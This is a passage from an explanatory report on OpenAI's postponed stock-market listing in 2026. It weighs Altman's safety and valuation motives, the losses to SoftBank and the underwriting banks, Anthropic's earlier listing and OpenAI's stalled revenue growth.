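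The reasons also affect one another. A safety scare can lower the price investors will pay, because it makes regulation or a pause more likely, and a missed sales target also lowers it. If Altman expected public investors to react badly to the September news, he could truthfully say that safety made it a bad time to list while also protecting the valuation. His words alone are not enough for outsiders to separate these motives. The June reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are better evidence of what started the delay because those sources described advice and objections before anyone needed a public justification.

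### What waiting cost and saved

SoftBank's shareholders were the first to lose money, as its shares fell 13% on 26 June, the day after the Times report. *OpenAI推迟IPO重创软银* (杨) calls this the largest one-day fall since August 2024. *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company expected to have about $65 billion invested in OpenAI by October, and that hopes of an early listing had helped its market value overtake Toyota's. Japan's Nikkei index lost 4.2% the same day as investors sold technology stocks, so the OpenAI news probably accounts for only part of SoftBank's fall.

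Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese bank Resona, explained why a delay of a few months mattered so much to SoftBank, a long-term investor. SoftBank owns stakes in hundreds of private companies that outsiders find hard to value, so investors pay less for its shares than its holdings appear to be worth. A daily market price for OpenAI would have removed some of the doubt about what those holdings are worth.

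SoftBank also has to repay a $40 billion bridge loan in March 2027. It took out the loan, which is meant to last until longer-term money arrives, to pay for its OpenAI investment. An autumn IPO would have made the loan easier to replace, because lenders accept listed shares as security more readily than private ones. SoftBank probably could not have sold its shares by March, since large holders usually have to wait several months after an IPO. A listing in the first half of 2027 could come after the repayment date.

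Others had counted on the listing too. Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which were leading OpenAI's IPO, slipped in June because a delay would postpone their fees. According to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, Brian White, a technology banker at Piper Sandler, said that the market needed OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before other software companies would follow. Of the two, only Anthropic has since listed.

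However, the June fall is not a reliable measure of the delay's effect on SoftBank's value. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's successful debut, SoftBank's shares fell more sharply than in June, by as much as 16.58%, during a wider sell-off of technology stocks, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). SoftBank owned about 13% of OpenAI, and its shareholders were evidently exposed to investors' changing views of AI whether or not OpenAI listed on time.

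Some analysts expected waiting to hurt OpenAI itself. *OpenAI: The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait*, a PitchBook note from the second quarter, scored the company only 3 out of 10 on a measure of governance and treated the public disagreement between its chief executive and finance chief as a warning sign. The same weaknesses that made OpenAI's need for money urgent would thus have made its shares harder to sell. PitchBook's Rolfes told Morningstar that OpenAI was "under capital pressure today". That overstated the urgency, because OpenAI could draw on the $122 billion from March, which Friar told staff gave it flexibility. By December the warning looked better founded, since private investors had proved reluctant to add much more.

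Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, told Morningstar that the first company to list can set the measures investors use, and that the second has to accept them or explain why it is different. Anthropic now has that advantage.

But waiting spared OpenAI a bad start as a public company. If it had listed in November on the strength of its third-quarter results, its new shareholders would have learned within weeks that growth had stalled. AI stocks fell on the Journal's report even though OpenAI's shares were not trading. If its newly listed shares had fallen sharply, shareholders could have filed the lawsuits Altman had long feared, especially if the S-1 had suggested that the summer's growth would continue.

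The stall does not yet show in OpenAI's quarterly results. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, OpenAI will take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because sales were still climbing during the summer. It would then take in another $12.5 billion in the first quarter of 2027, with no growth from the previous quarter. OpenAI could list early in the year, before it has to report that quarter, but investors already know about the stall and would ask about it. If it lists near the middle of the year, it will need sales to start growing again first.
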